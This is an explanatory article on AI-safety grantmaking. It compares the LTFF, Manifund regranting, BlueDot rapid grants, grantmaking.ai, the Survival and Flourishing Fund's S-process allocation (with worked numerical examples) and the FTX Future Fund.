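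EA Funds' *April 2023* grant report, for instance, lists $71,000 for one person's six-month stipend. In EA Funds' *December 2021* report, the alignment researcher Evan Hubinger recommended $305,000 for a summer fellowship that paired people from outside AI with mentors in AI safety. The fund was also the first to pay for Robert Miles's videos explaining AI safety, at a time when other funders doubted the value of reaching the public, according to ARM Fund's *Our grantmaking process*. (The ARM Fund, short for AI Risk Mitigation Fund, is an offshoot of the LTFF.)

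In nine years the LTFF made more than 820 grants totaling just under $35 million, an average of about $43,000 each. That total is roughly a fifth of Coefficient's single grant to Resolution.

By 2023 the fund had become closely tied to Open Philanthropy, as Coefficient was then called. Asya Bergal chaired the fund and worked at Open Philanthropy. Her supervisor there, Claire Zabel, sat on the board of the charity that housed EA Funds and regularly advised the head of EA Funds. Open Philanthropy paid all of EA Funds' running costs, although most of the LTFF's money came from other donors. According to EA Funds, some fund managers thought they should give Open Philanthropy's opinions more weight than its own evaluator thought necessary. So an applicant whom Open Philanthropy had turned down could not count on an independent opinion from the LTFF.

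After the FTX Future Fund, another large funder, collapsed in late 2022, both organisations wanted the LTFF to be visibly independent. Bergal agreed to step down as chair, and Zabel stopped advising EA Funds. Open Philanthropy replaced its fixed grant with a pledge to add $2 for every $1 that other donors gave over six months, up to $3.5 million. It made the same offer to a sister fund. It would not match gifts from the very largest donors, because the LTFF might have come to depend on one of them instead.

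The managers believed they could find $1 million of good grants a month. They expected about $120,000 a month from the public, which the match would turn into $360,000, so they would have to turn down $640,000 worth of good projects a month. EA Funds calculated that an extra $1.27 million in donations over the six months would close the gap if every dollar were matched to become three. But the total match would then have been about $4 million, which exceeded Open Philanthropy's cap, so the fund needed nearly $1.8 million in extra donations.

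Zabel wrote that the matching money would otherwise probably have gone to Open Philanthropy's other long-term future grants. A donor who thought the LTFF chose grants better than Open Philanthropy could therefore move two extra dollars to the LTFF for each dollar they gave, while a donor who thought Open Philanthropy chose better had a reason not to give.

Until 2024, the fund made 100 to 200 grants a year, worth $5 million to $6 million in total. In 2025 it made 20, worth $1.2 million. The drop was probably due more to the managers having less time and interest than to a lack of donations. The fund still had about $3.7 million when it closed in August 2026, more than three times what it had granted in 2025, although some of that money may have arrived late.

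In EA Funds' *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*, Caleb Parikh, who led the fund, gave several reasons for closing it. Other funders now ran large programmes for the same kinds of applicants, and the fund's managers had other work that seemed more valuable to them. One manager, Oliver Habryka, had just started Lightcone Commons. Many of the grants Parikh was most excited about went to individuals, to companies or to work close to politics, and these took a lot of time and created legal risks for CEA. Parikh had begun to avoid considering grants that CEA would find awkward.

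Parikh also argued against making grantmaking a full-time job. Full-time grantmakers lose touch with research and with building organisations, and they rarely learn enough about any one subject to back a good idea that most people dismiss. Their past commitments also make it hard for them to change course. But Parikh conceded that a programme of many small grants benefits greatly from dedicated staff.

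EA Funds is relying on full-time leadership to make the LTFF's replacement, the Transformative AI Fund, succeed. Its full-time head, Lowe Lundin, previously led AI grantmaking at the Astralis Foundation. EA Funds' Animal Welfare Fund grew after Karolina Sarek became its full-time head, and EA Funds believes that this was the main cause. In its last years the LTFF made 20 grants a year, very few for a fund that invites anyone to apply, which supports the case for full-time staff but doesn't settle whether part-timers choose better grants.

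EA Funds dropped the old name because Parikh thought the LTFF's record belonged to the people who had made its decisions, and that a new team shouldn't inherit a reputation it hadn't earned. The outgoing managers kept control of about $2.8 million of the remaining money, most of it to be spent through Lightcone Commons, and gave the new fund about $0.9 million to start with. Because Habryka was on both sides of this arrangement, Lightcone waived its 5 per cent fee. A reader replied that a bigger concern than the fee was that, in such a small field, the people handing out the money would be judging friends and former colleagues. The reader thought this was unavoidable but worth admitting.

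The Transformative AI Fund expects to make few grants above $300,000 and none above about $1 million. Lundin's team hopes open applications will turn up projects nobody had thought to ask for, whereas Coefficient's Project Tailwind starts from a list of organisations its staff would like to exist. If the fund's grants are about as large as the LTFF's were, its starting money will pay for a little over 20. It has promised quarterly reports, the first before the end of 2026. On 1 November, nearly three months after the launch, none of its grants were public, though EA Funds hadn't yet published that quarter's grants for any of its funds.

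### Manifund: many people who can each say yes

One of the LTFF's grants helped bring about a rival model. A manager had recommended about $200,000 for Manifold, a prediction market company, and in the April 2023 report was still happy with the grant, partly because Manifold was expanding into regranting. Austin Chen, formerly of Manifold, founded Manifund that year. Manifund announced that an anonymous donor had provided $1.5 million for the first round.

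Regrantors' budgets have ranged from $50,000 to $400,000. By mid-2026, 22 regrantors had made 331 grants worth $5.1 million. The average grant was about $15,400, but regrantors often fund the same project, so the average project received about $25,400. In the programme's 2025 cycle, five regrantors gave a total of $365,000 to Forethought, which studies how the world might handle superintelligent AI, while one regrantor gave $50 to an experiment on reducing the need for sleep.

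Letting regrantors decide alone changes which projects get money. Suppose 13 regrantors, the number active in 2025, all look at an unusual but excellent project, and each independently has a 20 per cent chance of seeing its merit. A committee that needs a majority will almost certainly reject it, but the chance that at least one regrantor funds it is 1 − 0.8¹³, or about 95 per cent. If each regrantor also has a 5 per cent chance of mistaking a harmful project for a good one, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.95¹³, or about 49 per cent. Regranting is therefore a good method when the worst a grant can do is waste money, but it is risky when a project could do serious damage.

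Manifund's main safeguard is that it publishes every grant, usually with the regrantor's reasons. Neel Nanda, who gave Forethought $200,000 of its $365,000, wrote that it had applied at his request, and other regrantors have disclosed ties to the groups they support. Outsiders can therefore criticise a decision, though usually after the regrantor has made it.

Publicity also attracts other donors. The researcher Gavin Leech asked for between $8,000 and $17,000 to update a survey of AI safety research. According to Richardson, in *Reviewing AI safety regranting*, two regrantors quickly gave $9,000. Open Philanthropy then learned of the proposal from a post by Manifund and added $5,000, and other donors gave $12,000. Leech ended up with $26,000 and put the surplus towards the next edition. A polished version for policymakers, which the larger budget was meant to cover, never appeared.

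### BlueDot: five days and a short form

BlueDot Impact, which took over Coefficient's career grants, has cut the hours the most. Its rapid grants pay for things like computing time, conference travel or a few weeks of living costs. An applicant spends about 15 minutes on the form and hears back in about five days. By 1 November 2026, BlueDot had made 1,181 of these grants, worth $3,498,551 in total, or just under $3,000 each on average. Nearly all date from 2026.

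In the 17 days before that count, BlueDot added 104 grants. If its roughly 20 staff had all spent every working day on nothing but these grants, they would have had about 18 hours for each, with no time left for the applications they rejected. They must have spent far less time than that on each grant.

BlueDot can do this partly because it often knows the applicants already. It tells applicants in *Rapid Grants* that people who have taken or taught its courses, or who are active in the field, are more likely to succeed. A course is a long, cheap assessment, but able people whom nobody in the community has met lose out. BlueDot makes any required checks before it pays and asks for a short report within 60 days of the end of the work.

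BlueDot has loosened its limits as the programme has grown. *We've given out USD50,000 in rapid grants*, an earlier announcement, set a maximum of $10,000 and said staff might call anyone who asked for more than $5,000. Staff looked for concrete work held up by a specific cost. The maximum is now $20,000, and applicants may ask for funding for time to explore something new. By late November 2026, BlueDot had made 1,362 grants totalling $4.3 million. The grants added that month averaged about $4,400, 50% more than the earlier ones. A mistake on a $3,000 grant costs little, but a funder that gives larger sums for vaguer plans should probably check more carefully.

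BlueDot also makes larger grants to people who are moving into AI safety or biosecurity full time. By 1 November it had made 95 of these, averaging about $59,500, and had taken an average of 12 days to decide on them. The average grant is larger than the LTFF's, and the decisions are much faster than the six to eight weeks the LTFF's successor aims for.

### grantmaking.ai: a public competition

In the summer of 2026 Anton Makiievskyi, an individual donor, put $1 million into a round of grants on a new website, grantmaking.ai. Most of each application was public, and anyone could comment. Three reviewers, Leech, Ryan Kidd and Marcus Abramovitch, chose among projects asking for $5,000 to $50,000. According to *$1M AI x-risk grant round is live on grantmaking.ai*, they aimed to finish by 28 July, 15 days after the deadline for priority review. The best commenters would get $100,000 of the budget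 to grant as they chose, which also gave the organisers a way to find new grantmakers.

The round drew 581 applications and funded 33 of them, or 5.7 per cent, with an average grant of $30,303. The organisers screened out 143 applications, and reviewers endorsed 91. At least 58 endorsed projects therefore received no money from the round. Before the results, a member of the team had told a prospective applicant that the field seemed to have more money than great applicants. The endorsements suggest otherwise for small projects, unless reviewers endorsed many projects they considered only decent.

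The acceptance rate is similar to that of ACX Grants, a better-known competition run by Astral Codex Ten, a blog popular with rationalists. *ACX Grants Results 2025* (2025) reports 42 grants from 654 applications, or 6.4 per cent. It says that the organisers rejected some great ideas because they couldn't study them deeply enough to feel comfortable.

| Programme | Grants | Average grant | Acceptance rate | Time to a decision |
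| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LTFF, 2017–2026 | 820+ | about $43,000 | unknown | six to eight weeks (successor's aim) |
| Manifund regrants, to mid-2026 | 331 | about $15,400 | unknown | days, at best |
| BlueDot rapid grants, to 1 November 2026 | 1,181 | about $3,000 | unknown | about five days |
| grantmaking.ai, first round | 33 | about $30,300 | 5.7% | about two weeks after the priority deadline |

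An acceptance rate for regranting wouldn't mean much anyway, because regrantors like Nanda invite some of their own applicants.

A public competition offers more chances to catch a mistake than one regrantor or a short form, but only if people judge independently. One reader of the announcement worried that reviewers would follow the first few comments or be swayed by famous names, and suggested collecting their opinions privately before any discussion. The organisers replied that they had considered hiding reviewers' scores from one another but had decided against it for this round.

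The programmes also overlap more than they appear to in the table. All three grantmaking.ai reviewers are Manifund regrantors, Manifund paid out the money, and Kidd was one of the two regrantors who funded Leech's survey. Hubinger made grants for both the LTFF and Manifund. An applicant these few people don't think highly of has fewer independent chances of funding than there are programmes.

### Timaeus

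In 2023 Jesse Hoogland and several colleagues wanted to find out whether a new line of research they called developmental interpretability was worth pursuing. It uses a mathematical theory of learning to study how structure forms inside a neural network during training, particularly when the network changes abruptly. Four Manifund regrantors, Hubinger, Kidd, Abramovitch and Rachel Weinberg, gave the team $143,200, its first research funding.

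Hubinger had mentored Hoogland in the MATS programme and so already knew things that another grantmaker would have needed many hours to discover. Regranting works best when the regrantor has this kind of knowledge. But the four funders did not all decide independently. Manifund's *Why self-fund your regranting* says that Weinberg and Kidd added money because of Hubinger's funding and endorsement.

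The team founded a research organisation, Timaeus, which later received $500,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Richardson, who works for Manifund, thinks Timaeus would probably have won the later funding anyway, but that the regrants got it started several months sooner. Hoogland agrees that they sped up the start by several months, but is fairly sure that the public backing also helped secure the later funding. Timaeus then joined with researchers from the UK AI Security Institute to form Resolution, which won Coefficient's $160 million.

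Manifund's *When you donate can matter more than where* treats this as an investor would a start-up. Timaeus raised $599,700 in 2023. Manifund assigns Timaeus 20 per cent of the credit for Resolution's grant, or $32 million, which is 53 times what it raised that year. By that estimate, the $143,200 is now worth $7.6 million, more than the $5.2 million Manifund had budgeted for regranting in its entire history.

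The 20 per cent is a guess, which Manifund calls conservative. If Timaeus deserves less than about 14 per cent of the credit, the stake is worth less than the regranting budget. More fundamentally, a share price reflects what investors expect to get out of a company, while Coefficient's $160 million is the cost of research that Resolution has yet to do. If the research fails, the early donors will have helped to start an expensive project that produced nothing useful.

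Manifund cites Timaeus and a handful of other grants as evidence for its whole programme, arguing that because giving depends on rare hits, "looking at a few successes can prove the value of our program." By the logic of hits-based giving, this is true of the money already spent if one grant did more good than the entire programme cost and no other grant did harm.

But a donor deciding whether to fund the next round needs to know the method's average return, and one past success is poor evidence of that. A bad regranting programme might back 201 projects, as Manifund has, at the same average cost of $25,400, with each project having a 1 in 600 chance of producing $7.6 million worth of good and otherwise producing nothing. The expected return is $7.6 million / 600, or about $12,700 per project, half of what the donor pays. Yet the chance that at least one of the 201 succeeds is 1 − (599/600)²⁰¹,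 or about 28 per cent. If a hundred donors each funded such a programme, about 28 of them would have a success worth more than everything they had spent. They could cite it when raising money for the next round, but a new donor persuaded by it would lose half the money on average.

Manifund cites other successes. It gave $2,500 to Neuronpedia, and Anthropic and Google DeepMind now use Neuronpedia's tools for examining the inside of AI models. It also gave about $37,000 to ChinaTalk, a part-time newsletter that grew into an organisation with five full-time staff. Several successes are harder to attribute to luck than one, but Manifund picked these in hindsight too, with help from an AI system that it asked to rank its best grants. The recipients were also good enough to attract other funders, so some would have done well without Manifund. An outsider could run a fairer test by picking grants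 at random from Manifund's record of every grant and investigating what happened to each.

grantmaking.ai could go further, because it also knows whom it turned down. In a few years someone could compare the 33 funded projects with the 58 or more that reviewers endorsed and the round didn't fund. The comparison would still favour the funded group somewhat, since the reviewers presumably gave the money to the projects they liked best.

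## The Survival and Flourishing Fund: allocation by simulated turns

The Survival and Flourishing Fund, Jaan Tallinn's main channel for grants, combines Manifund's method, in which each regrantor spends a separate budget, with grantmaking.ai's, in which three reviewers chose from a common pot. Each adviser gets an imaginary share of Tallinn's money, and a program spends the shares a thousand dollars at a time. The advisers discuss the likely result and revise their inputs before anyone is paid.

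The Survival and Flourishing Fund calls itself a "virtual fund" because it organises applications and advice while donors make the grants. The mathematician Andrew Critch set it up in 2019 with about $2 million that originally came from Tallinn. Critch developed the allocation method, the S-process, with others including Oliver Habryka, who says in *Podcast Austin and Oli on funding and incubating projects* that he is generally very proud of that work. According to the fund's *SFF Grant & Application Announcements*, the first round distributed $2.01 million. The total through the 2025 round is about $146 million, including some grants organised through another programme, Lightspeed Grants.

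Tallinn publishes his priorities, which guide the advisers but don't bind them. The general aim is the long-term survival and flourishing of sentient life, and most of the money goes to work on AI. Tallinn has also promised at least $5 million towards a prize for starting inspections between leading AI companies, aimed at security risks that arise before a model's release. In 2026 the fund added small separate rounds for climate change, animal welfare and human self-enhancement. Part of its case for the last two is that the way people treat animals may influence the values of future AI systems, and that people with enhanced intelligence might keep pace with machines.

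### Speculation grants

Applicants use one form to apply for both the next funding round and a speculation grant, a quick grant made before the round ends. *SFF's Speculation Grants Program* describes about 40 "speculators" who can each approve these grants from a budget that is typically $400,000. Most organisations receive the money within a month of approval, while the full round takes six to eight months.

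A speculation grant is also how most applications enter the round. According to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF 2026 S-Process Grant Round Application Announcement*, only applicants who have received one from a speculator are guaranteed consideration, and over 95 per cent of the applications evaluated in past rounds had one. The fund's advisers, called recommenders, can admit an application without one but rarely do.

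The fund subtracts the early money from the round's recommendation. If a speculator has given Y dollars and the round recommends Z, the applicant gets a further max(0, Z − Y). In 2025 the Center for AI Safety had already received $433,911 when the round recommended $289,000. The center got nothing more, but it didn't have to return the difference.

Speculators have a reason to choose well, because the recommenders' later opinions determine their future budgets. In the fund's own example, Alice has $200,000 and approves $50,000 for the Beta Institute. When the round ends, the recommenders' estimates put the value of that $50,000 at $33,000, on a scale where the best dollar of the round is worth $1. Tallinn chooses how much to add to speculators' budgets in total, which in this case comes to three times the assessed value of their grants. Alice's new budget is therefore:

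$200,000 − $50,000 + 3 × $33,000 = $249,000

She never receives any of this herself. With a multiplier of three, her budget grows if the recommenders value her grant at more than about $16,700. The programme as a whole shrinks only if Tallinn adds less in total than the speculators granted.

The rule rewards speculators for predicting what recommenders will like, which could make the two groups' choices more alike. The groups already overlap, since five of the nine recommenders who made their names public in 2025 are also on the fund's list of speculators. The program leaves out a speculator's own estimates when it values that person's grants. Speculators can still back something the recommenders won't value, at some risk to their budgets. In 2024 the Mathematical Metaphysics Institute received $260,000 in speculation grants, but the recommenders thought it should get $53,000. A year later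 it received $235,000, while the recommenders suggested $85,000.

### Marginal value curves

Tallinn and the fund's staff choose the recommenders. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer who was a recommender in the second round of 2021, published a long account of that round. He reports that Tallinn looked for a variety of perspectives and a mix of new and returning people, then left part of the choice to chance. Recommenders declare their conflicts of interest at the start. A recommender who has a conflict with an applicant can answer questions about it but can't direct money to it.

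Each recommender then estimates how much good the next dollar would do at every level of funding. In 2021 this took three numbers per applicant: the value of the first dollar, the amount beyond which more money would be useless, and how sharply the curve between those points should bend. The default was a straight line:

value of the next dollar = value of the first dollar × (1 − money received / most the applicant could use)

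If an applicant could use at most $400,000, the dollar after the first $200,000 is worth half as much as the first dollar. The value of each additional dollar can't rise along the curve, so the curve can't represent a salary that is useless unless it is fully funded.

The recommenders' numbers have no common unit, so Ana's 10 and Ben's 10 may mean quite different things. If Ana multiplied all her numbers by a hundred, her choices would be the same. Recommenders also enter a curve for "hold", which represents keeping the money for a later round.

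In 2021 the recommenders met four times, for hours each time, and the software showed where they disagreed most. They could change their curves until late in the last required meeting, when they could already see roughly how much each applicant would get.

### Taking turns

As Mowshowitz describes it, the program cycles through the recommenders. On each turn, it gives $1,000 of one recommender's share to the organization where the next dollar would do the most good according to that recommender's curves, given everything already allocated. It stops when the money runs out.

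The fund's current announcements don't mention turns. *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) says that the "S" stands for "simulation", and that the process lets the recommenders and Tallinn simulate many ways of delegating his money. It also says the process favours applicants whom "at least one Recommender is excited to fund", which is the main consequence of taking turns. *Introducing Lightcone Commons*, about a newer platform that uses the S-process, still describes people taking turns to give to their best remaining opportunity. So the basic rule seems to have survived, though the fund has added several steps since 2021.

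When Tallinn set out his giving commitment for 2020 to 2024 in *Jaan Tallinn's Philanthropic Pledge*, a reader asked for a worked example of the S-process. Suppose Ana and Ben are the only recommenders and direct $200,000 each. They are considering three projects, P, Q and R, and value each dollar as follows:

| | Ana | Ben |
| --- | --- | --- |
| P, first $100,000 | 10 | 0 |
| P, next $100,000 | 3 | 0 |
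| Q, first $100,000 | 6 | 9 |
| Q, next $100,000 | 1 | 2 |
| R, up to $200,000 | 0 | 5 |

In their first hundred turns each, Ana gives to P and Ben gives to Q, so both projects have $100,000. Ana would have funded Q next, but Ben has already funded the part she values at 6, and she values the next part at only 1. She gives her second $100,000 to P, where she values it at 3, and Ben gives his to R, where he values it at 5. P ends up with $200,000, Q with $100,000 and R with $100,000.

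Ben can do better by pretending that Q is worthless, so that his money goes to R from the start. After Ana has put $100,000 into P, nobody has paid for Q, so her second $100,000 goes to Q. P gets $100,000, Q gets $100,000 and R gets $200,000. Ben loses nothing he cares about and gains another $100,000 for R. The total good done rises from 1.4 million to 1.9 million by his own numbers, but falls from 1.9 million to 1.6 million by Ana's.

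This is funging again, done through the curves. Ana could also hide her interest in Q, hoping that Ben will fund it. If both hide their interest, Q gets nothing, and both are worse off than if they had been honest.

Mowshowitz found such temptations strong, especially near the end, when recommenders could see how a small change would move large sums. He thought everyone resisted them. Tallinn might give recommenders who manipulated the process less money to direct, or not ask them back. But both deterrents depend on somebody noticing the manipulation, and a recommender who lowers an estimate after a discussion may simply have been persuaded.

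He suggested that the program first fund the applicants that most recommenders would support if each were giving out all the money alone, and then divide the rest among them. In the example, the first $100,000 for Q could come from the common pot. Ana and Ben would then have $150,000 each, so P and R would each get $150,000. Ben could still gain by hiding his interest in Q, but R would get only $50,000 more instead of $100,000. *Lightcone Commons* describes a similar remedy, in which people who want to fund the same project share its cost.

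### How much each recommender directs

Ana and Ben had equal shares, but Tallinn doesn't have to trust his recommenders equally. He draws a curve for each of them, showing how much he values the next dollar that person directs. He might trust someone with the first million dollars and be much less keen on the fifth. The shares can decide whether a project gets anything:

| Ana directs | Ben directs | P | Q | R |
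| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $300,000 | $100,000 | $200,000 | $200,000 | $0 |
| $200,000 | $200,000 | $200,000 | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| $100,000 | $300,000 | $100,000 | $100,000 | $200,000 |

In Mowshowitz's round, the largest amount a recommender directed was about twice the smallest, not counting money that recommenders chose to hold.

The same curves can show what a larger budget would have funded. In 2025 Tallinn's curves extended $5 million beyond what he was giving. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025) used them to list funding opportunities for other donors. METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, would have received $220,000 of an extra $5 million, or $1.21 million of an extra $15 million. New donors can use the list to get twelve people's advice without paying for another round.

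Tallinn can adjust the amounts after the simulation, and he can also make grants that the process didn't recommend. Some recommended grants fall through because they are too hard to arrange.

### The 2025 round

The 2025 round recommended $34.33 million, far more than the $10 million to $20 million the fund had expected. Twelve recommenders worked in three tracks, including two specialised ones, Freedom and Fairness, that the fund had introduced a year earlier. The fund's *S-Process Tracks* argues that a panel seeking consensus may neglect values that have come to look left-wing or right-wing, even if they would benefit everyone. The Freedom track is for work on free speech, privacy and self-government, and the Fairness track is for work on monopolies, discrimination and access to AI in poorer countries.

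| Source | People | Expected | Recommended | Per person |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Main track | 6 | $6–12 million | $14.97 million | $2.5 million |
| Freedom track | 3 | $2–4 million | $13.99 million | $4.7 million |
| Fairness track | 3 | $2–4 million | $1.80 million | $0.6 million |
| Synthetic mean | none | – | $3.58 million | – |

On average, a Freedom recommender directed nearly eight times as much money as a Fairness recommender. Tallinn's curves and final adjustments largely control these amounts, so he presumably liked what the Freedom recommenders chose. Every recommender could fund any eligible applicant, and much of the Freedom recommenders' money went to work that had little to do with freedom. Applications aimed at freedom alone received only $1.11 million from all sources. If Tallinn wanted the tracks to give two political outlooks similar weight, they didn't do so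 in 2025.

MIRI received a recommendation of $1,607,000, with $1,561,000 from the Freedom track and $46,000 from the Main track. Conflicts of interest may explain part of the difference. Two of the six Main track recommenders, Malo Bourgon and Nate Soares, run MIRI, and under the rules Mowshowitz described they couldn't have funded it. Even so, MIRI's case shows how much a few supporters can affect the size of a recommendation. About a third of the 88 recommendations the fund published came entirely from one track.

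The last row of the table, the synthetic mean, is a simulated recommender that the fund added in 2024. Its curves are the average of all the recommenders' curves, weighted so that each person has equal influence. This helps projects that many recommenders like but few put first. In the example with Ana and Ben, a simple average would value the first $100,000 of P at 5, Q at 7.5 and R at 2.5, so the synthetic mean would start by funding Q, although Ana prefers P.

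The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) got $431,000 of its $756,000 from the mean, more than from any track, and nothing from the Main track. The safety research group FAR AI got $676,000 of its $919,000 from the mean. MIRI got nothing from the mean, but the average recommender may still have valued its work, since the Freedom track had probably already paid for whatever that recommender would have wanted to fund.

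An applicant's recommended funding can change sharply from one year to the next. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024) lists $54,000 for MIRI and $1,146,000 for the Center for AI Safety. The next year, MIRI's figure was thirty times higher and the Center's was down by three quarters, though the round was almost twice as large. Some of this may reflect changes in what the organisations needed, but turnover among recommenders may also have contributed. Six of the twelve recommenders are in the Main track, which provided most of the Center's money from the 2024 round, and none of the publicly named Main track recommenders served in both years. A charity that hires staff based on one good round is taking a considerable risk.

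### Matching pledges

In 2025 the fund also began offering matching pledges. An applicant can ask for part of its grant as a promise to match outside donations, and chooses a deadline and a rate, from 25 cents to $4 for each dollar it raises. It can also ask for a baseline sum with no conditions. In the first year, 29 applicants took pledges totaling $8.83 million, and 22 of them chose a dollar-for-dollar rate. A further $0.88 million had the same conditions but had already been awarded as speculation grants.

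Applicants who ask for a pledge get a higher score. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *Matching grants for fundraising outside of the S-Process* explains the calculation. The program first runs the simulation without matching and adds up the value of each applicant's grant on the recommenders' curves. It then adds the value of the outside donations needed to claim the pledge, allowing for the chance that the applicant won't raise them all. Dividing this total by the grant's value gives the "leverage multiplier". The program multiplies every recommender's curve for that applicant by the multiplier and runs the simulation again.

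Suppose an applicant's first dollar is worth 10, and the value of each further dollar falls in a straight line to zero at $400,000. The first run gives the applicant $100,000, all as a pledge that it is certain to claim.

| Matching rate | Outside donations needed | Leverage multiplier |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $4 per dollar raised | $25,000 | 1.2 |
| $1 per dollar raised | $100,000 | 1.7 |
| $0.25 per dollar raised | $400,000 | 2.3 |

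An applicant that chooses to match dollar for dollar therefore starts the second run with its first dollar valued at 17 instead of 10, so it will probably get more money than an equally good applicant that wants an ordinary grant.

The multiplier is calculated as if the pledge brought in all the outside money needed to claim it, but some of that money would have arrived anyway. Donations count even if the donor is a large foundation, promised the money before the pledge existed, or has never heard of the pledge. GovAI chose the lowest rate and must raise about $2.8 million to claim its $696,000. An organisation with large regular donors may be able to raise that much without extra effort, and it still gets the biggest boost for choosing the lowest rate. An applicant can exclude a regular donor from its match but doesn't have to.

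The fund hopes that pledges will give its grantees a wider range of donors and make them less dependent on Tallinn. It also wants those donors to help decide how much each group should get. MIRI had to raise its matching donations by the end of 2025. According to MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026), it raised $1.8 million from small donors and claimed $1.6 million in matching. The $1.6 million was the full amount recommended for MIRI in the round, so its $215,000 speculation grant must have been conditional too. These figures don't show whether the pledge persuaded anyone to give.

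### How applicants gained in 2021

Mowshowitz's round distributed $9.6 million. In his account, money was less scarce than good places to put it, and any one recommender in control of the whole budget would have handed back a substantial part of it. Funding an applicant mostly had to seem better than doing nothing, and the size of the grant then depended heavily on how much the applicant could plausibly spend.

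The straight-line curve shows why asking for more worked. A recommender's money flows to an applicant until the next dollar there is worth no more than a dollar elsewhere. On a straight line, that happens at:

grant = most the applicant could use × (1 − value of a dollar elsewhere / value of the first dollar)

Suppose a dollar elsewhere is worth 4.

| Value of first dollar | Most it could use | Grant |
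| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | $200,000 | $120,000 |
| 20 | $200,000 | $160,000 |
| 10 | $400,000 | $240,000 |

The applicant gains $40,000 by convincing the recommender that its work is twice as good, but $120,000 by convincing the recommender that it could use twice as much money. Recommenders could bend the curve to correct for this, but Mowshowitz thought they didn't correct nearly enough, and he found it rather dishonest to draw a curve just to produce the desired grant. He noticed that nobody entered values that differed by factors of ten or a hundred, though honest estimates of impact probably should. Compressing the values hurts the best projects most. If its first dollar were valued at 1,000, the $200,000 applicant would get almost all the money it could use.

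The designers were planning to let recommenders draw any falling curve, which would remove the bias of the straight line. But a large request could still influence the recommender who draws the curve. An organisation that receives the money also has a reason to spend it all, since an unspent balance makes the next large request harder to justify.

Having a plan that was easy to explain also helped applicants. Recommenders readily accepted that a group writing AI policy papers was doing something useful, and they had come to count "influence" as an achievement even when nobody could say what it would lead to. A group that had failed at several ambitious projects looked less competent than one with a few small successes. Judging groups this way is nearly the opposite of hits-based giving, in which a funder expects most projects to fail.

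Knowing insiders helped, most obviously because insiders heard about the fund and knew how it worked. The recommenders were also short of time, so usually only one of them looked into an applicant, for a few hours at most, and many applicants got no investigation. Recommenders often had to rely on an impression they or a friend already had. Mowshowitz says that some six- and seven-figure grants were based on remarkably little information. More than half of the money went to organisations that openly identified with effective altruism, although the fund has no formal connection with the movement. Mowshowitz, a critic of effective altruism, disliked this result but praised the other recommenders' effort and good faith. Being too close to a recommender could also reduce an applicant's grant. Mowshowitz had to stay out of the decision on Lightcone, and he believes it got less as a result.

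These faults are serious, but a committee with the same few hours and the same friends would have had them too. It would also have turned down projects that only one member believed in, whereas taking turns lets that member fund them. MIRI could hardly have won $1.6 million in 2025 from a panel that needed most of its members to agree.

As with regranting, the drawback is that one enthusiast can also fund something the others think harmful, a problem researchers call the unilateralist's curse. The program treats a recommender who thinks a project mediocre much the same as one who thinks it a disaster, because neither gives it money and the curves don't go below zero. The 2021 recommenders dealt with the problem by talking to each other, and several applicants that had been in line for money got none after other recommenders objected. Mowshowitz wanted recommenders to be able to enter negative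 numbers that everyone could see. The program couldn't simply subtract them, since Ana's minus 10 and Ben's plus 10 have no common unit, but Ben would at least know that Ana was alarmed.

The fund's existing safeguard is weak. At first, any recommender could keep a grant off the public list but could not stop the grant itself. Mowshowitz's group unanimously gave up that power, because not using it would have looked like approval. Recommenders can now publicly disown a grant. In 2025, at least two disowned the grant to the company Ovelle Bio, which still received a recommendation of $667,000.

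How well the method works therefore depends on who the recommenders are and how much they know. A project needs only one enthusiastic recommender, but an unknown applicant may struggle to get any of the twelve, who are busy, to read past the first page. The fund requires recommenders only to skim the applications that have speculation grants. Mowshowitz proposed paying assistants to investigate every applicant before the recommenders began. That would probably help unknown applicants more than any change to the algorithm.

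## Two cryptocurrency fortunes: the FTX Future Fund and Vitalik Buterin's gift

The S-process depends on Tallinn owning the money that his recommenders share out. In 2022 a new funder, the FTX Future Fund, committed almost as much in four months as the Survival and Flourishing Fund has recommended in its history. By the end of that year its donor's companies were bankrupt, and lawyers were asking grantees for the money back.

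### The Future Fund's nine months

Sam Bankman-Fried, an effective altruist, owned most of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX and the trading firm Alameda Research. His FTX Foundation launched the Future Fund on 28 February 2022. Nick Beckstead, who had worked at Open Philanthropy, ran it with a small team that included the philosopher William MacAskill, a founder of effective altruism. In *Announcing the Future Fund*, Beckstead, Aschenbrenner and colleagues (2022) wrote that they planned to give away at least $100 million that year and thought they could spend up to $1 billion.

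The Future Fund team used its first year to test ways of giving money away quickly. In *Future Fund June 2022 Update*, Beckstead, Aschenbrenner and colleagues (2022) reported 262 grants and investments worth about $132 million.

| Route | Grants and investments | Total | Average | Spent on AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Regrantors | 168 | $31 million | $185,000 | $11 million |
| Open call | 69 | $27 million | $390,000 | $5 million |
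| Staff's own choices | 25 | $73 million | $2.9 million | $5 million |

Only about 15 per cent of the money went to AI. Biological risks and effective altruism itself each received more. The staff chose one AI project, and regrantors chose 60. Their grants included $5 million for Ought, which was building an AI research assistant, and $490,000 for a summer course in machine learning and safety.

The regranting programme was much larger than the one Manifund started a year later. FTX Future Fund's *Announcing the Future Fund's Regranting Program* describes a first group of 21 people, and by April there were more than 100, with budgets from $100,000 to a few million dollars. Staff checked each proposed grant for possible harm and conflicts of interest, usually within 72 hours, and tended to approve it if they found no problems. They paid regrantors based on the amount and quality of their grantmaking,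 with a bonus if the fund later funded a project that the regrantor had funded first.

Even so, more than half of the regrantors had made no grants by June, and together they had used less than a third of the $100 million set aside for them. Eleven grants of $500,000 or more made up $23 million of the $31 million.

Staff liked the results. They thought they would have missed most of these projects, but would have been happy to fund about 80 per cent of them, by value, without giving the regrantors' opinions special weight. On those figures, regrantors were useful mainly for finding projects, since their freedom to fund things the staff would not have funded affected only about $6 million.

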